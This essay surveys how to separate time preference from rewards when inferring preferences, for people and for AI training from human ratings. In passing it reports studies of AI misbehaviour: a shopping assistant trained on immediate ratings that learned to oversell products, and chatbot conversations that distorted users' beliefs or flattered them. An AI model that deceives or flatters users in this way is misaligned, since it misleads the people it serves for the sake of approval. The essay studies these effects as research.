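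Following one person through several environments may be better, as Rolland and colleagues suggest in their conclusion. One person's tastes are more likely to stay the same for a few months than two people's tastes are to match. An observer also can't change someone's discount factor, but can sometimes change when an action's benefits arrive. If the observer knows the reward of one action in every state, such a change also works as an exclusion restriction and may identify γ.

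But the person has to notice the change and adapt to it. If learning workers didn't realise that work no longer affected experience, they would keep working 56 percent of the time. The observer would then infer that work was worth 0.24 more to them than staying out, when the true figure is −0.5. The theorems also assume that people treat each environment as permanent. Real changes can affect rewards as well as prospects, such as when a gym shortens its waiting list by opening a nicer building.

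Limited data is another obstacle. The observer needs reliable choice probabilities for every state in every environment, and one person's exercise log may cover only a few hundred days. Pooling data from several people would help, but it would bring back the assumption that they share rewards.

### Learning both from one investor

With stronger assumptions about rewards, a single person's behaviour can be enough to infer their preferences. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study an automated adviser that learns a client's preferences from how she invests and spends. In their continuous-time model, she divides her wealth between a safe bond and a risky stock. Her discount weights can follow almost any pattern over time, so they might, for example, be higher in the years when her children are at university.

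Under certain conditions, an investor's complete investment and spending plan identifies both her discounting and her utility functions, with the utility functions known up to scale and an added constant. The argument starts at the final date, when there is no later period to discount. The share of her wealth that she holds in stocks then depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar to her falls as she gets richer, which identifies her utility from final wealth. Comparing her spending with her wealth at that date gives her utility from spending. Once both utility functions are known, her earlier choices identify the discount weights.

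The first step is easy to do by hand in a simple case. Suppose the client never spends along the way, and her utility from final wealth x is x to the power θ, divided by θ. She should hold a fraction α of her wealth in stocks, and

θ = 1 − (μ − r) / (α σ²)

where μ − r is the stock's expected return above the bond's and σ is its volatility. If the extra return is 3 percent a year, the volatility is 20 percent and she holds only stocks, θ is 1 − 0.03/0.04, or 0.25. No discount factor appears in the formula.

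This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the rewards here can depend only on how much the client spends and on her final wealth, and the adviser knows how the market behaves. No similar restriction links a person's comfort at home to their fitness.

The theorem also requires the adviser to know what the client would do at every date, for every level of wealth and every current discount weight. A record of trades is not enough. In practice, only one discount weight applies at each date, so the client would have to provide a plan covering situations that never arise.

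For actual records, the three researchers propose a more modest method, which assumes a constant discount factor γ and a formula for utility, then searches for the values that make the client's choices most likely. They prove that the likelihood is level at the true values and concave around them, which helps a search that starts nearby but doesn't guarantee that the true values are the only solution. If the formula were flexible enough to fit the choices at every γ, the likelihood would have a flat ridge running through the true values, and the search could stop anywhere along it.

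## Beliefs, risk and tight budgets that look like impatience

The automated adviser knows how the market behaves and assumes that its client does too. Almost every method so far has made a similar assumption. The observer estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each action leads to each state, then assumes the person believes the same probabilities. Abbring and Daljord, like most economists, build this assumption into their model as "rational expectations". If the person expects something different, the observer can mistake the difference for time preference.

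Suppose someone with a γ of 0.95 believes that a promised reward has a 0.8 chance of surviving each period of waiting. A reward one period away then counts for 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, of its value, and a reward t periods away counts for 0.76 to the power t. Someone with a γ of 0.76 who fully trusted the promise would make the same choices. Their behaviour would differ only if someone guaranteed the reward. A guaranteed reward ten periods away would count for 60 percent of its value to the first person and 6 percent to the second.

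The size of the error depends on the true risk. If the reward is actually safe, the observer estimates γ at 0.76. If it survives with probability 0.8 and the observer's transition probabilities include that risk, the estimate is 0.95, which is correct. If the true probability is 0.9, the estimate is 0.76 / 0.9, or 0.84. Optimism raises the estimate instead. Someone who overlooked a real 20 percent risk would appear to have a γ of 0.95 / 0.8, or 1.19, and the observer could at least tell from a value above 1 that something was wrong.

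People can also be wrong about what their actions achieve. Exercise raises Ana's chance of being fit by 0.5, but suppose she thinks the increase is only 0.25. An observer who knew her rewards and used the true figure would estimate her γ at 0.25, half its real value. Telling her the truth would make her exercise more, but it would not change the behaviour of someone who was impatient and already well informed.

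Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) warns that a wrong transition model can distort the inferred rewards, and proposes estimating the rewards, the agent's beliefs and the real transition probabilities together. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) tested a standard algorithm on demonstrations from users who misunderstood the effects of their actions. The algorithm failed to learn their rewards when it assumed they knew the real transition probabilities, but succeeded with a separately learned model of their beliefs.

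Choices alone can't supply those beliefs, because the recipe for fitting any γ works with any transition probabilities the person might believe in. The most direct solution is to ask Ana how likely she is to be fit if she exercises and if she doesn't, and use her answers in place of the true frequencies. If she reports her beliefs accurately, the estimate of her γ returns to 0.5. But stated probabilities are often rough, and here an error of 0.05 in the difference between her answers would change the estimate by about 0.1.

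### A risk of unknown size

A constant risk lowers γ but leaves discounting exponential if the person knows the size of the risk, and makes discounting hyperbolic if they don't. Suppose a person thinks a promise is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 50 percent chance of failing in each period. The chance that it survives one period is 0.75, two periods 0.625 and three periods 0.5625. The first period of waiting therefore cuts the reward's value by 25 percent, the second by 17 percent and the third by 10 percent. Later periods reduce the value by less because a promise that has lasted that long is probably safe.

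In continuous time, a reward with a constant risk of loss λ is still available after time t with probability exp(−λt). According to Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, the biologist Peter Sozou proposed in 1998 that people who don't know λ treat it as a draw from an exponential distribution. If its mean is k, its density is (1/k) exp(−λ/k), and the average chance that the reward survives is

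∫ exp(−λt) (1/k) exp(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. This is exactly the hyperbolic formula, although the person has no time preference at all.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) use the gamma distributions, a more general family that includes the exponential. They prove that the plain formula fails in problems without a last period, because its weights shrink so slowly that a steady positive reward has an infinite total value. Their examples therefore use gamma distributions that make very small risks less likely.

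On any one day, a person who is unsure of the risk makes the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter. But Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that the two change their minds in opposite directions. The person with a k of 1 a day prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. If that person discounted only because they were unsure of the risk, 30 days without a loss would lower the expected risk from 1 a day to k / (1 + 30k), or 1/31. The $110 due the next day would then be worth 110 / (1 + 1/31), or about $107, so the person would wait. An observer can therefore distinguish the two by following one person over time, but not with a single questionnaire.

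The simulated investor in Schultheis and colleagues' experiments also becomes more patient. She spends her income at first, when everything might soon end, and starts investing once that risk seems lower. The researchers then inferred her discounting from when she switched, since spending and investing must be equally good at that moment. The method found approximately the right parameters, but it was given her rewards.

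Uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can produce the same reversals as present bias. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, a blackbird chooses between watching a raspberry bush and a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 3, and the blackberries are worth 135 and should ripen on day 5. Each has a 10 percent chance of ripening on each earlier day, and crows have a 20 percent chance of taking the fruit each day. At the start, the expected value of waiting is 58 for the blackberries and 55 for the raspberries. If both are still there and unripe after day 2, it is 76 for the blackberries and 80 for the raspberries, so the bird switches to the raspberries.

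The bird switches because early ripening now seems less likely, and that possibility had added more value to the larger reward. Switching benefits the bird, so committing to its first choice would only harm it. Before attributing such a reversal to present bias, a researcher needs to know whether the person was sure when the reward would arrive.

Experimenters can separate doubt from time preference by randomising the delivery risk. In the opening example, they could guarantee the reward for half the participants, chosen at random. Those with the guarantee would behave as though γ were 0.95 and the others as though it were 0.76. The ratio of the second to the first, 0.8, would measure how far people trusted the ordinary promise. Experimenters should also vary the delay, because Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that doubts about a promise can add a discount rate that declines with the waiting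 time. However, participants who like certainty for its own sake, as Andreoni and Sprenger's seemed to, would look more patient than they are under the guarantee.

### When money is short

A person who is short of cash has a good reason to want money now. Suppose someone with a γ of 0.95 has $200 to spend this period and $400 next period, can't borrow, and gets a reward equal to the logarithm of spending. Before any discounting, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them now as it will be next period. An observer who ignored this would estimate their γ at 0.95 / 2, or about 0.48.

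Free borrowing can hide γ even when people don't borrow against the experimental payments, as Dean and Sautmann (2020) show in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*. Two people each earn 3 in both periods and can borrow or save at zero interest. One has a γ of 1 and spends 3 in each period. The other has a γ of 0.5 and spends 4 and then 2. With the same logarithmic reward, each person values an extra unit of money equally at either date, because 1/3 = 1 × 1/3 for the first and 1/4 = 0.5 × 1/2 for the second. Both would therefore be indifferent between a small payment now and the same payment later, even if they planned to spend it the day it arrived.

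Dean and Sautmann tested whether finances affect such choices among 1,013 households in Mali. In three consecutive weeks, the head of each household chose between various amounts that day and about $0.60 a week later. On average, they treated money now as worth about 4.7 times as much as money in a week, which would naively imply a weekly γ of 0.21. The ratio fell by about 0.4 when a household received an extra $100 from sources it had little control over, and rose by about 0.3 after an unexpected expense such as an illness or a theft.

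These comparisons are within the same household, so fixed differences in patience can't explain them. But $100, about three times the median weekly income, changed the ratio by less than a tenth. Short-term shocks therefore don't explain why the ratio was so high, though a lasting lack of credit or real impatience might.

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, instead randomised whether 3,821 low-income Americans answered a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the first of their two studies, the before-payday group typically had 31 percent less in the bank. About a thousand people in that study divided $500 between an earlier and a later cheque. People surveyed before payday put about $5 more on the earlier cheque when it was immediate than when it was four weeks away, while people surveyed after payday put about $5 less on it.

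A shortage of cash explains this gap of $10.60 better than greater present bias before payday, though an analyst could interpret it as either. The same participants also chose between a short survey soon and a longer one later, and the researchers found no such gap in those choices. Greater present bias should affect both kinds of choice, but a shortage of cash doesn't make a survey more tedious. The effect was small, about 2 percent of the budget, and the shortage was brief and predictable. Lasting poverty could have a much larger effect.

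Researchers can test for this bias by giving a randomly chosen group a cash windfall and repeating the questions. If those people start to look more patient, some of their earlier apparent impatience came from a shortage of money. In an exercise log, the scarce resource may be time. Someone working double shifts this month may skip the gym without discounting next month at all. An unexpected free afternoon would be the equivalent of the cash windfall.

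### Consequences that people overlook

Even people who know the facts may not use them when they choose. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) considers a person who plans with a simplified picture of the task because full planning would take too much effort. If that picture omits the effect of exercise on fitness, the person will behave as though γ were 0, however much they care about the future. If it includes the effect at half its true size, the apparent γ will be half the real one, as in Ana's case.

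The difficulty of the calculation can also distort results based on dated payments. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found that people whose choices were more hyperbolic also tended to be less consistent and less sure of their answers. Making the problems more complex made choices more hyperbolic. The hyperbolic pattern was nearly as strong in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, so time preference could not have caused it there.

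Suppose a person's true γ is 0.9 a year, but they find the calculation hard and move every valuation a fifth of the way towards one half. They value a reward a month away at 0.89 instead of 0.99, which implies an annual γ of only 0.26. They value a reward ten years away at 0.38 instead of 0.35, which implies 0.91. The same mistake makes them look very impatient over short delays and slightly too patient over long ones.

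Carvalho and colleagues found no sign that poverty also makes people neglect the future. Each extra percentage point of interest reduced the earlier cheque by about $45 before payday, when people were short of cash, and about $47 after it, so both groups responded about equally to the return from waiting.

A researcher can detect inattention by asking people what they expect each action to lead to, then reminding a random half of them of those consequences just before they choose. If the reminded half chooses differently from the rest, people had been overlooking some of the consequences. For dated payments, a task that requires the same calculation but has no delays can measure how much of the apparent discounting comes from the calculation.

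### Habits and differences between people

Habits can bias the estimate of γ in either direction. In the labour example, if learning workers have got used to working and like it a little more than novices do, the observer will mistake the habit for concern about the future and overestimate γ. Habits can also hide concern about the future. If a gym announces a prize for attendance next year and members keep to their old routines, an observer who ignores habit will conclude that they don't care about next year.

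The remedy is to include past choices in the state. The effect of past choices on rewards or on the available options can even identify time preference, under conditions given in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

But differences between people can look like habit. Suppose one person exercises on 80 percent of days and another on 20 percent, and neither is affected by what they did the day before. Their pooled log shows exercise on 68 percent of the days after exercise and 32 percent of the days after rest. An analyst who treated them as one person would infer a strong habit, worth 1.5 units of log-odds. Khan, Ponomareva and Tamer (2019) study how far panel data, which follow the same people over several periods, can separate habit from lasting differences between people. In general, the data are consistent with a range of habit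 strengths, and observing more periods narrows that range.

Differences in rewards can also make people look patient when they are not. Suppose every woman in the labour example has a γ of 0. Half of them like work and choose it 70 percent of the time at every level of experience, and the other half choose it 30 percent of the time. After many years, those who like work have more experience. In the pooled data, 34 percent of novices, 46 percent of learning workers and 61 percent of seasoned workers choose to work.

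An observer who applied the usual exclusion restriction to these percentages would estimate γ at 0.87. The women ignore the future completely, but the observer sees that learning workers work more than novices and concludes that the women are thinking ahead. Sorting people into types can help, though the result may then depend on how the analyst sorts them, as it did in the Iowa study.

With a long record of each woman, analysts could see the mistake, because her own rate of work would stay the same as she gained experience. If individual records are too short, they can use a mixture model to infer how common each hidden type is and how each type behaves. Kasahara and Shimotsu, two of the Iowa researchers, showed in 2009 when panel data are enough to do this. Analysts can then estimate γ separately for each type.

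### The assumed shape of the noise

All these estimates also depend on the formula that converts choice shares into differences in value. With the usual noise distribution, someone who chooses an action 38 percent of the time values it about 0.5 less than the alternative. With a different distribution, the same share could mean a difference of 0.2 or 0.8.

Ana's last-day exercise rate of 27 percent put the reward of exercise at −1. On the first day, the total value of exercise relative to rest is −1 + γ. Her first-day rate of 38 percent therefore implies a γ of 0.5 only if that rate corresponds to a value difference of −0.5.

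Now suppose the observer knows only that the noise is symmetric, and keeps the other two values fixed. Since 38 percent lies between 27 and 50, the difference could be anything between −1 and 0, so γ could be anything between 0 and 1. γ can vary widely without an extreme change in the noise distribution. If a difference of −0.8 led her to exercise 38 percent of the time, instead of the usual formula's 31 percent, γ would be 0.2. If a difference of −0.2 led to 38 percent instead of 45, γ would be 0.8.

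The result about unrestricted noise that Abbring and Daljord cite comes from Norets and Tang's *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (2014). Norets and Tang calculated choice probabilities from Rust's bus model with a γ of 0.999, then checked which other values of γ could explain them. With unrestricted noise, every value between 0 and 1 could, even though they assumed that running costs are linear in mileage. When they required the noise to stay fairly close to the usual distribution, they could still rule out only values below 0.52.

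When Norets and Tang held γ at its true value and changed how quickly the buses gained mileage, the predicted replacement rates varied little with the shape of the noise, except at the highest mileages. The inferred costs, however, could be five times too large. An analyst may therefore be able to predict behaviour under new conditions without knowing the noise distribution, but this result doesn't cover the case where γ is also unknown.

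An experiment can measure the shape of the noise, which otherwise has to be assumed because choices under fixed conditions don't reveal it. On days when exercise has no later benefits, a researcher could offer Ana surprise bonuses of different sizes and record how often she exercises at each one. If a bonus worth 0.5 raises her rate from 27 to 38 percent, then 38 percent does mean a difference of −0.5, and her γ is 0.5. If a bonus of 0.2 is enough, the difference is −0.8 and her γ is 0.2. The method requires many choices and a bonus whose value to her rises in proportion to its size.

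## Designing comparison data for AI value learning

Developers who train AI systems on human preferences usually ask people questions instead of observing their everyday choices. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares two segments of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons. Chatbot developers do the same with pairs of chatbot responses. Because developers write the questions, they can specify when each outcome occurs, which an observer with only an exercise log can't do.

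### The same two outcomes at different dates

Suppose raters choose between a week of feeling fit and a free restaurant meal. For half the raters, picked at random, either option would come straight away. For the other half, either would come in twelve months. Let r be how much more rewarding the fit week is than the meal, and let D(t) be the weight on a reward t months away. If the log-odds of choosing the fit week are proportional to discounted reward, then

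L(t) = s × D(t) × r

where s is larger when choices are less noisy. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, so L(0) is s × r, and dividing gives

L(12) / L(0) = D(12)

Both s and r cancel when the log-odds for the delayed choice are divided by those for the immediate one. If 73 percent of raters choose the fit week when it is immediate and 65 percent when it is a year away, the log-odds are about 1.0 and 0.6. A reward a year away therefore has 0.6 times the weight of an immediate one, and γ is the twelfth root of 0.6, or about 0.96 a month.

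The method needs only the difference between the two rewards, which is all that pairwise comparisons can identify about them, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains.

Two delays are enough to estimate γ, but a third is needed to test whether a single γ fits all the delays. At 24 months, an exponential discounter's log-odds should be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. A hyperbolic discounter who matches the first two results would have log-odds of 0.43, and a present-biased person with a β of 0.8 would have log-odds of 0.45. A third delay may therefore rule out exponential discounting, but distinguishing the other two would take more delays. One of the delays also has to be zero, because β applies equally to everything that isn't immediate.

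The calculation assumes that raters would enjoy both outcomes as much next year as today, expect to receive them, and aren't unusually short of time or money now. Above all, it assumes that the noise is the same at every delay.

### When the noise depends on the delay

Suppose a rater doesn't discount at all but finds it hard to imagine next year, so the noise in their choices is 1.67 times as large for outcomes a year away. The log-odds would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, as they would for someone with a yearly weight of 0.6. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that rescaling the rewards has the same effect on noisy preferences as changing the amount of noise. Researchers therefore often ignore the noise level. This is harmless unless the noise differs between the conditions being compared.

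The error can also go the other way. An impatient rater might ignore the dates and ask only which outcome is better. The log-odds would then be 1.0 at both delays, and the rater would look perfectly patient.

Adding a small immediate bonus to one of the options can reveal both problems. Suppose a random half of the questions offer $5 today to anyone who chooses the fit week, whenever the week itself would come. If the noise is the same at both delays, the bonus should raise the log-odds of choosing the fit week by the same amount. If it raises them by 0.5 for immediate outcomes but only 0.3 for distant ones, the distant choices are noisier. Measured in bonuses, the fit week is worth 1.0 / 0.5 = 2 when it is immediate and 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 when it is a year away, so these raters aren't discounting.

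Comparing chances of the same outcome at different dates, as in the experiments with money and tea, also avoids the problem. If raters are evenly split between a 30 percent chance of a fit week now and a 50 percent chance of one in a year, the yearly weight is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. This holds however noisy the choices are, as long as the noise is symmetric and raters treat probabilities consistently. Neither option is certain, so a preference for certainty shouldn't matter much.

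### How many comparisons it takes

With n independent comparisons, the standard error of a log-odds estimate is about 1 / √(n p (1 − p)), where p is the share choosing the first option. In the example, 1,000 comparisons per delay give standard errors of 0.071 for the immediate log-odds and 0.066 for the delayed ones. The standard error of the ratio is

√(0.066² + 0.6² × 0.071²) / 1.0 = 0.079

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of 0.6 plus or minus about 0.15. With 10,000 comparisons per delay, the margin shrinks to about 0.05. The monthly γ then lies between about 0.95 and 0.96, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the smaller sample.

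The monthly range from the smaller sample matters for distant consequences, even though it looks narrow. Over five years, the two ends of that range give weights of about 0.02 and 0.24. A system using the lower weight would need a benefit to be fourteen times as large before acting on it as a system using the higher weight would.

Outcomes that raters feel strongly about give more precise estimates. If 88 percent chose the fit week when it was immediate, the log-odds would be 2.0 and 1.2, and 1,000 comparisons per delay would give a margin of 0.09 instead of 0.15. If only 62 percent chose it, the margin would be 0.29. But when choices are very lopsided, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the noise.

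Checking the other assumptions takes much more data:

- Telling the hyperbolic pattern from the exponential one, 0.43 from 0.36, takes nearly 20,000 comparisons at each of the three delays for an 80 percent chance of success.
- Correcting for unequal noise with the $5 bonus takes about 10,000 comparisons in each of four groups to bring the margin back to 0.15. That is twenty times as many comparisons as when the noise is known to be equal, although a larger bonus would help.
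- Estimating one person's γ is the hardest. Someone who answered 100 questions at each delay would have an estimated yearly weight of 0.6 plus or minus 0.5.

These figures also assume that answers are independent. If each rater answers ten questions at a single delay, and answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows from 0.15 to about 0.21. Showing every rater all the delays is usually better, because a rater's general fondness for fitness then affects both log-odds.

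### Why ordinary chatbot ratings don't identify γ

In the usual model of comparisons, a rater adds up the rewards in each segment and tends to choose the larger sum. Knox and colleagues give a version with discounting. The log-odds of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 are

(r₁,₀ + γ r₁,₁ + γ² r₁,₂ + …) − (r₂,₀ + γ r₂,₁ + γ² r₂,₂ + …)

where r₁,₂ is the reward in segment 1 two steps after its start. If the same event comes early in some segments and late in others, these data contain the variation in delay that the restaurant example created on purpose. But when each segment has only one step, every term with γ disappears. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to chatbots work this way, with a whole answer as the single step, so the data fit any γ equally well.

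An answer may still have effects for months, and raters may consider them. Suppose a student asks for help with a program. One answer supplies a fix, which is worth 2 now. The other explains the bug, which is worth 1 now and gives the student a skill worth 2 in a year. A rater who gives next year a weight of 0.6 prefers the explanation by 1 + 0.6 × 2 − 2, or 0.2. A rater who gives it a weight of 0.3 but thinks the skill is worth 4 has the same preference. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn only the difference of 0.2, not the weight or the skill's value that produced it.

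When people compare segments of behaviour, they seem to consider what would happen after each segment ends. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet with one that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. Adding up the rewards so far favours the first car, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues therefore propose a model in which raters judge segments by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one, counting its later consequences. In a delivery game, this model predicted people's preferences better than adding up the rewards did.

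Comparisons based on regret depend on γ again, but its effect is again mixed with that of the reward. If a rater who knows Ana's rewards compared her two first-day options by regret, the log-odds would be −0.5, the same as in Ana's own choices. This result would fit her true reward of −1 for exercise and γ of 0.5, but it would also fit a reward of −0.5 and a γ of 0.

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret identify the reward and γ together, but only in the sense that every reward-and-γ pair that fits the comparisons has the same optimal policies in that environment. The true and false pairs both meet this condition, because resting is best under either. If fitness arrived on the same day as the exercise, resting and exercising would be equally good under the true pair, but exercising would be better by 0.5 under the false pair.

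Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the rewards in a segment to the rater's own estimate of what will follow it. This helps when raters have false beliefs. A chess player may prefer a game in which they capture the queen, and an algorithm that only adds up rewards would treat capturing queens as a goal in itself. With a separate estimate of the future, the algorithm can learn that the player only wants to win, even if the player misjudges the position. But they define the rater's goals in the limit as γ approaches 1, so their method assumes patience instead of measuring it. Their formula still suggests that it is useful to ask raters to compare segments that end in the same state. The estimates of the future are then equal and cancel, so any preference must come from the rewards along the way.

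### The γ in current training

Discount factors in chatbot training are settings for the training algorithm. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, and developers rarely explore other values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward scores the entire response, so there is no reason to favour its early words over its late ones. Some programs use a value slightly below 1 in one step of the calculation, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this only reduces random variation in training and leaves the final reward undiscounted.

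Developers who choose a lower γ mostly want models to finish in fewer steps. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), discounting shortened models' answers without reducing their average accuracy, though the lower values of γ could reduce it in one experiment. *GEM* (2025) trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, and a lower γ pushed it towards halving the range with each guess, which is the shortest strategy. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a different γ for each type of reward and found that a low γ for correct answers made the model give up quickly on promising but slow approaches.

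The "period" in these studies is a word fragment or a turn, so the numbers don't translate into preferences about months. *ProCredit* (2026) calculates that with a γ of 0.95 per turn, each extra turn cuts the credit that earlier turns get for later success by 5 percent, regardless of what happens in that turn. The first turn of an eight-turn task then gets 70 percent of the credit for success at the end, and the first turn of a sixteen-turn task gets 46 percent, whether the user waited a minute or a day.

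These settings can still distort a learned reward. In the programming example, the 0.2 already includes a discounted benefit from next year. An algorithm that treats the 0.2 as an immediate reward and discounts it again would undervalue the explanation if it came late in a conversation. Knox and colleagues suspect it is best to use the rater's own γ both to infer the rewards and to plan with them. But they call this advice speculative, because a rater's γ isn't observable, people often don't discount exponentially, and nobody had studied the problem rigorously.

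### Whose preference a rating records

A rating can mix up what the rater wants now, what the rater thinks the user wants, and what the user will endorse after living with the consequences. These three can differ even when everyone agrees about the rewards.

In the programming example, a rater who gives next year a weight of 0.6 prefers the explanation by 0.2. If the same rater answers on the student's behalf and assumes that students are in a hurry, they might give next year a weight of only 0.3 and prefer the quick fix by 0.4. A year later, when the student has the skill and there is no delay left to discount, the explanation is better by 1.

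If half the raters answer for themselves and half for the student, about 48 percent of them will choose the explanation. An analyst who knew the rewards would infer a yearly weight of 0.45 from this, which is neither the raters' own weight nor the one they attribute to the student. Instructions to choose the "more helpful" answer don't resolve this because they don't specify whom the answer should help, or when. A developer can avoid the problem by stating in the question which perspective raters should take and recording it with the answer.

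Some developers use AI raters in place of people, and several studies have tested how language models choose between sooner and later rewards. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum one month, six months, one year or five years later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or various sums after 1 to 60 months, and found that the choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues for such forced choices because they separate reward from delay, and expresses the value of an option as a discount weight times a reward, as above.

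These experiments use the right kind of question, but the model is the one answering. If such a model rates answers, its tendencies go into the reward function along with those of the people it is meant to represent. The questions are also about money, so interest rates and utility curvature could distort its answers, as they can with people.

### Asking again after the consequences

One way to learn what users endorse is to ask them after an outcome has arrived. Their rating then involves no further delay, so it should reflect the reward itself. Dividing a person's advance valuation of the outcome by this later one would give the discount weight if people predicted accurately. But their predictions are often wrong, and correcting them can change the valuation much more than time preference does.

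In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from "hindsight" ratings, given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether a television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. A language model played the customers and raters during training. The researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

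The first assistant had learned to make products sound better than they were. Its users rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before they knew the outcome and 2.65 afterwards, while the second assistant's average went from 3.69 to 3.71. Buyers regretted 64 percent of their decisions with the first assistant and 23 percent with the second, measured by whether they wanted to return the item.

The ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 because people had believed something false. An analyst could mistake this fall for impatience, since people seemed happy at first and unhappy about what came later, but the outcome followed within the same session, so there was almost nothing to discount. Hindsight ratings are therefore a good remedy for misleading answers, but they don't measure γ unless the researcher has accounted for beliefs separately.

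Three ratings would separate the effects of beliefs and delay better than two. The person gives the first before knowing the outcome, the second after learning exactly what will happen but while it is still, say, three months away, and the third once it has happened. The change from the first to the second reflects beliefs. The change from the second to the third reflects the delay, along with any change in tastes or errors in predicting how the outcome would feel. Even the third rating isn't a perfect standard, because a student who has learned a skill may have forgotten how tedious the explanation was.

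Waiting to measure the effects of advice can change whether it appears harmful. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies as a control. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had received personal advice reported following it. Their well-being had dipped compared with the control group's just after the conversation, but there was no difference at the follow-up. A system that treated following advice as approval would have counted most of these conversations as successes, while one that used well-being on the day would have counted the advice as harmful.

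In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from more than 500,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude. Users were more likely than average to approve of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. They were less likely than average to approve when the conversation showed that they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. But when they had come to believe something false, their approval was still above average, presumably because most hadn't noticed. So later feedback can correct only the mistakes that people discover.

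Users had chosen to rate these conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, Sharma and colleagues selected the answers that a standard preference model scored highest. This didn't change the frequency of disempowering answers much, so the bias in the raw thumbs ratings may not fully carry over to models trained on preferences.

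The length of the interaction that people rate also matters. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), a chatbot talked to simulated users for five turns. Choosing the best-rated answer at each turn could lower satisfaction with the whole conversation, because some answers were acceptable on their own but harmful together. Rating the whole conversation fixes this without anyone having to know γ, but only for consequences that appear before the conversation ends.

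### What usage can and can't reveal

Usage data are cheap and plentiful, but they have the same problem as the exercise log, except that the benefit comes first and the harm later. An evening with a chatbot may be more enjoyable than calling a friend but leave the user lonelier next month. Usage data alone don't show whether someone who keeps choosing the chatbot doesn't mind the loneliness much, discounts it heavily because it comes later, or doesn't expect it.

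Experiments can measure the delayed harm directly. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 users of AI assistants to give them up for either 14 days or one day, with the result its title describes. The study included only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, so it leaves out those who valued AI more than that. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, which was long enough to show an effect that a rating of one answer would miss.

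Longer studies usually provide weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, but only 439 answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. However, users chose for themselves whether to use companions. The paper corrects for drop-out statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about who left.

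All three studies suggest that heavy use is a poor guide to what is good for people later. None of them shows whether users discount the later effects or don't know about them. Telling a random half of the users in the deactivation experiment about its result would help distinguish these explanations, as the reminders described earlier would for exercise.

### Five designs compared

Apart from randomised delays, the main designs for separating γ from rewards come from methods described earlier. All of them could work in an AI language tutor. The company could announce that lessons will count towards a certificate from next month, tell learners that access ends on a fixed date, or offer to block games during study time. It could also follow one learner through several exam schedules. In each case, the tutor would learn from how people respond to a known future change.

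| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes | How it can fail | Tried in AI training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised delays | The weight on each delay, and so γ; a third delay tests the exponential form | Equal rewards and equal noise at every delay | Raters ignore the dates or doubt the promise | No known example with human raters; *EconEvals* and *Utility Engineering* tested language models this way |
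| Announced future changes | γ, or a short list of possible values | The announcement doesn't affect today's rewards | People miss it, distrust it or get excited early | No known example |
| Known end dates | γ, from how behaviour changes near the end | Rewards stay the same until the end | People stop trying early or savour the last sessions | No known example |
| Commitment offers | Whether people expect to be present-biased, but not γ by itself | The offer has no other attraction | Naive people refuse it; others want flexibility | No known example |
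| One person in several environments | Rewards, if γ is known; γ too, if one action's reward is known | Tastes stay the same and the person adapts | Too few choices in each environment | Only with simulated agents |

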